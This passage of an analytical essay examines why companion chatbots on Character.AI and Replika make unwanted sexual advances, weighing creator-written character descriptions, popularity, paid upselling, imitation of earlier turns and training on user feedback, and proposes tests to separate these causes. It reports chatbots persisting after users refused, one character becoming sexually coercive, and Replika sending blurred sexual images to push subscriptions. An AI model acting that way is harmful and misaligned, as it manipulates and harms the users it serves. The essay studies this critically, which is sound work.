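So a user who picks a popular character at random is more likely than not to get one whose creator suggested romance. When such a character makes an advance the user didn't ask for, the creator may have asked for it. Sometimes the user is the creator. One person in Chang and colleagues' sample had made a character who became sexually coercive and held the user captive, and wondered whether listing "possessive" as one of his traits had caused it.

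The table also shows a kind of selection that happens without rerolls or training. The odds that a description involves violence are about twice as high among popular characters as among random ones. Half of the popular characters had exchanged at least 29 million messages with users, while the typical random character had exchanged about 800. If more users choose intense characters, the average chat becomes more intense even though the model hasn't changed. However, popularity doesn't reflect only users' taste, because older characters have had more time to gather messages and the site may have promoted some of them.

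Character descriptions written by strangers can't explain the complaints about Replika, because each user there has one companion and chooses its traits. Comparing the two apps therefore shows that unwanted advances don't depend on user-written characters. The ParentsTogether Action tests can't separate the effect of the description from that of the model, because the testers used existing characters. Sending the same messages to a character with a neutral description would separate the two effects.

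### Romance sold as an upgrade

Replika had a commercial reason for its chatbot to flirt. Some reviewers received a blurred sexual picture followed by an offer to subscribe, in one case within seven messages. Since these advances led straight to a payment screen, the company's design is a more direct explanation for them than other users' rerolls.

Of the 483 reviews with enough detail to classify, 93 described this sales tactic and 106 described unwanted photos. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, so together they account for between 22% and 41% of the classified reviews. Not every photo was part of a sales pitch, but the range suggests that product features played a substantial part in the complaints. Many complaints remain unexplained, including those from people who had already paid.

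The same explanation works poorly for Character.AI. In 2024, its subscription offered faster messages and early access to new features, according to 404 Media, and the company said it would never support pornography. Character.AI could still benefit if flirting kept people on the site, but that would be a different mechanism.

### Imitation of earlier turns

A model also tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, as Meta's experiment with emojis suggested. This could explain some of the 177 reviews about persistence, because a sexual exchange already in the conversation may influence the next reply more than a short "no" does. The user might then have to start a new chat.

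Imitation explains the beginning of a scene less well. In 79 Replika reviews, the chatbot became sexual very early, sometimes in its opening messages, before the user had written anything suggestive to copy. On Character.AI, though, a character could be imitating its creator's greeting from the start.

ParentsTogether Action has published full transcripts of its tests, which could help separate these causes. A researcher could mark the first romantic line in each chat and note whether it came from the greeting, the tester or a later reply by the character. The tests covered only 50 characters, too few to give reliable rates for the whole site, but the results would show how often the model's replies introduced the romance in these chats.

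### Testing for training on users' choices

Namvarpour and colleagues give a reason to suspect that feedback plays a part. They cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots, and argue that a chatbot trained on their feedback may suit other people poorly. This is a version of the minority explanation in which one demographic group supplies most of the data. They infer it from who uses the app, and the reviews can't be used to test it because they don't give the reviewer's sex or age.

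User feedback can't have caused any unwanted advances Replika made before its model learned from that feedback. The complaints that began in 2017, when the company relied more on replies written by people, probably include some of these advances. These early complaints don't show what caused the much larger number in 2022.

The earlier test, in which each version of a model gets the same messages in new chats, could be adapted to measure unwanted advances. The messages would follow a fixed script that includes some polite refusals, so that testers couldn't steer the chat, and the characters would have neutral descriptions. If the filter and paid features stayed the same, a steady rise in advances across versions would suggest that the model was the cause. Each release may also bring new training text, so the company would have to train a version without users' choices before it could attribute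 the rise to those choices.
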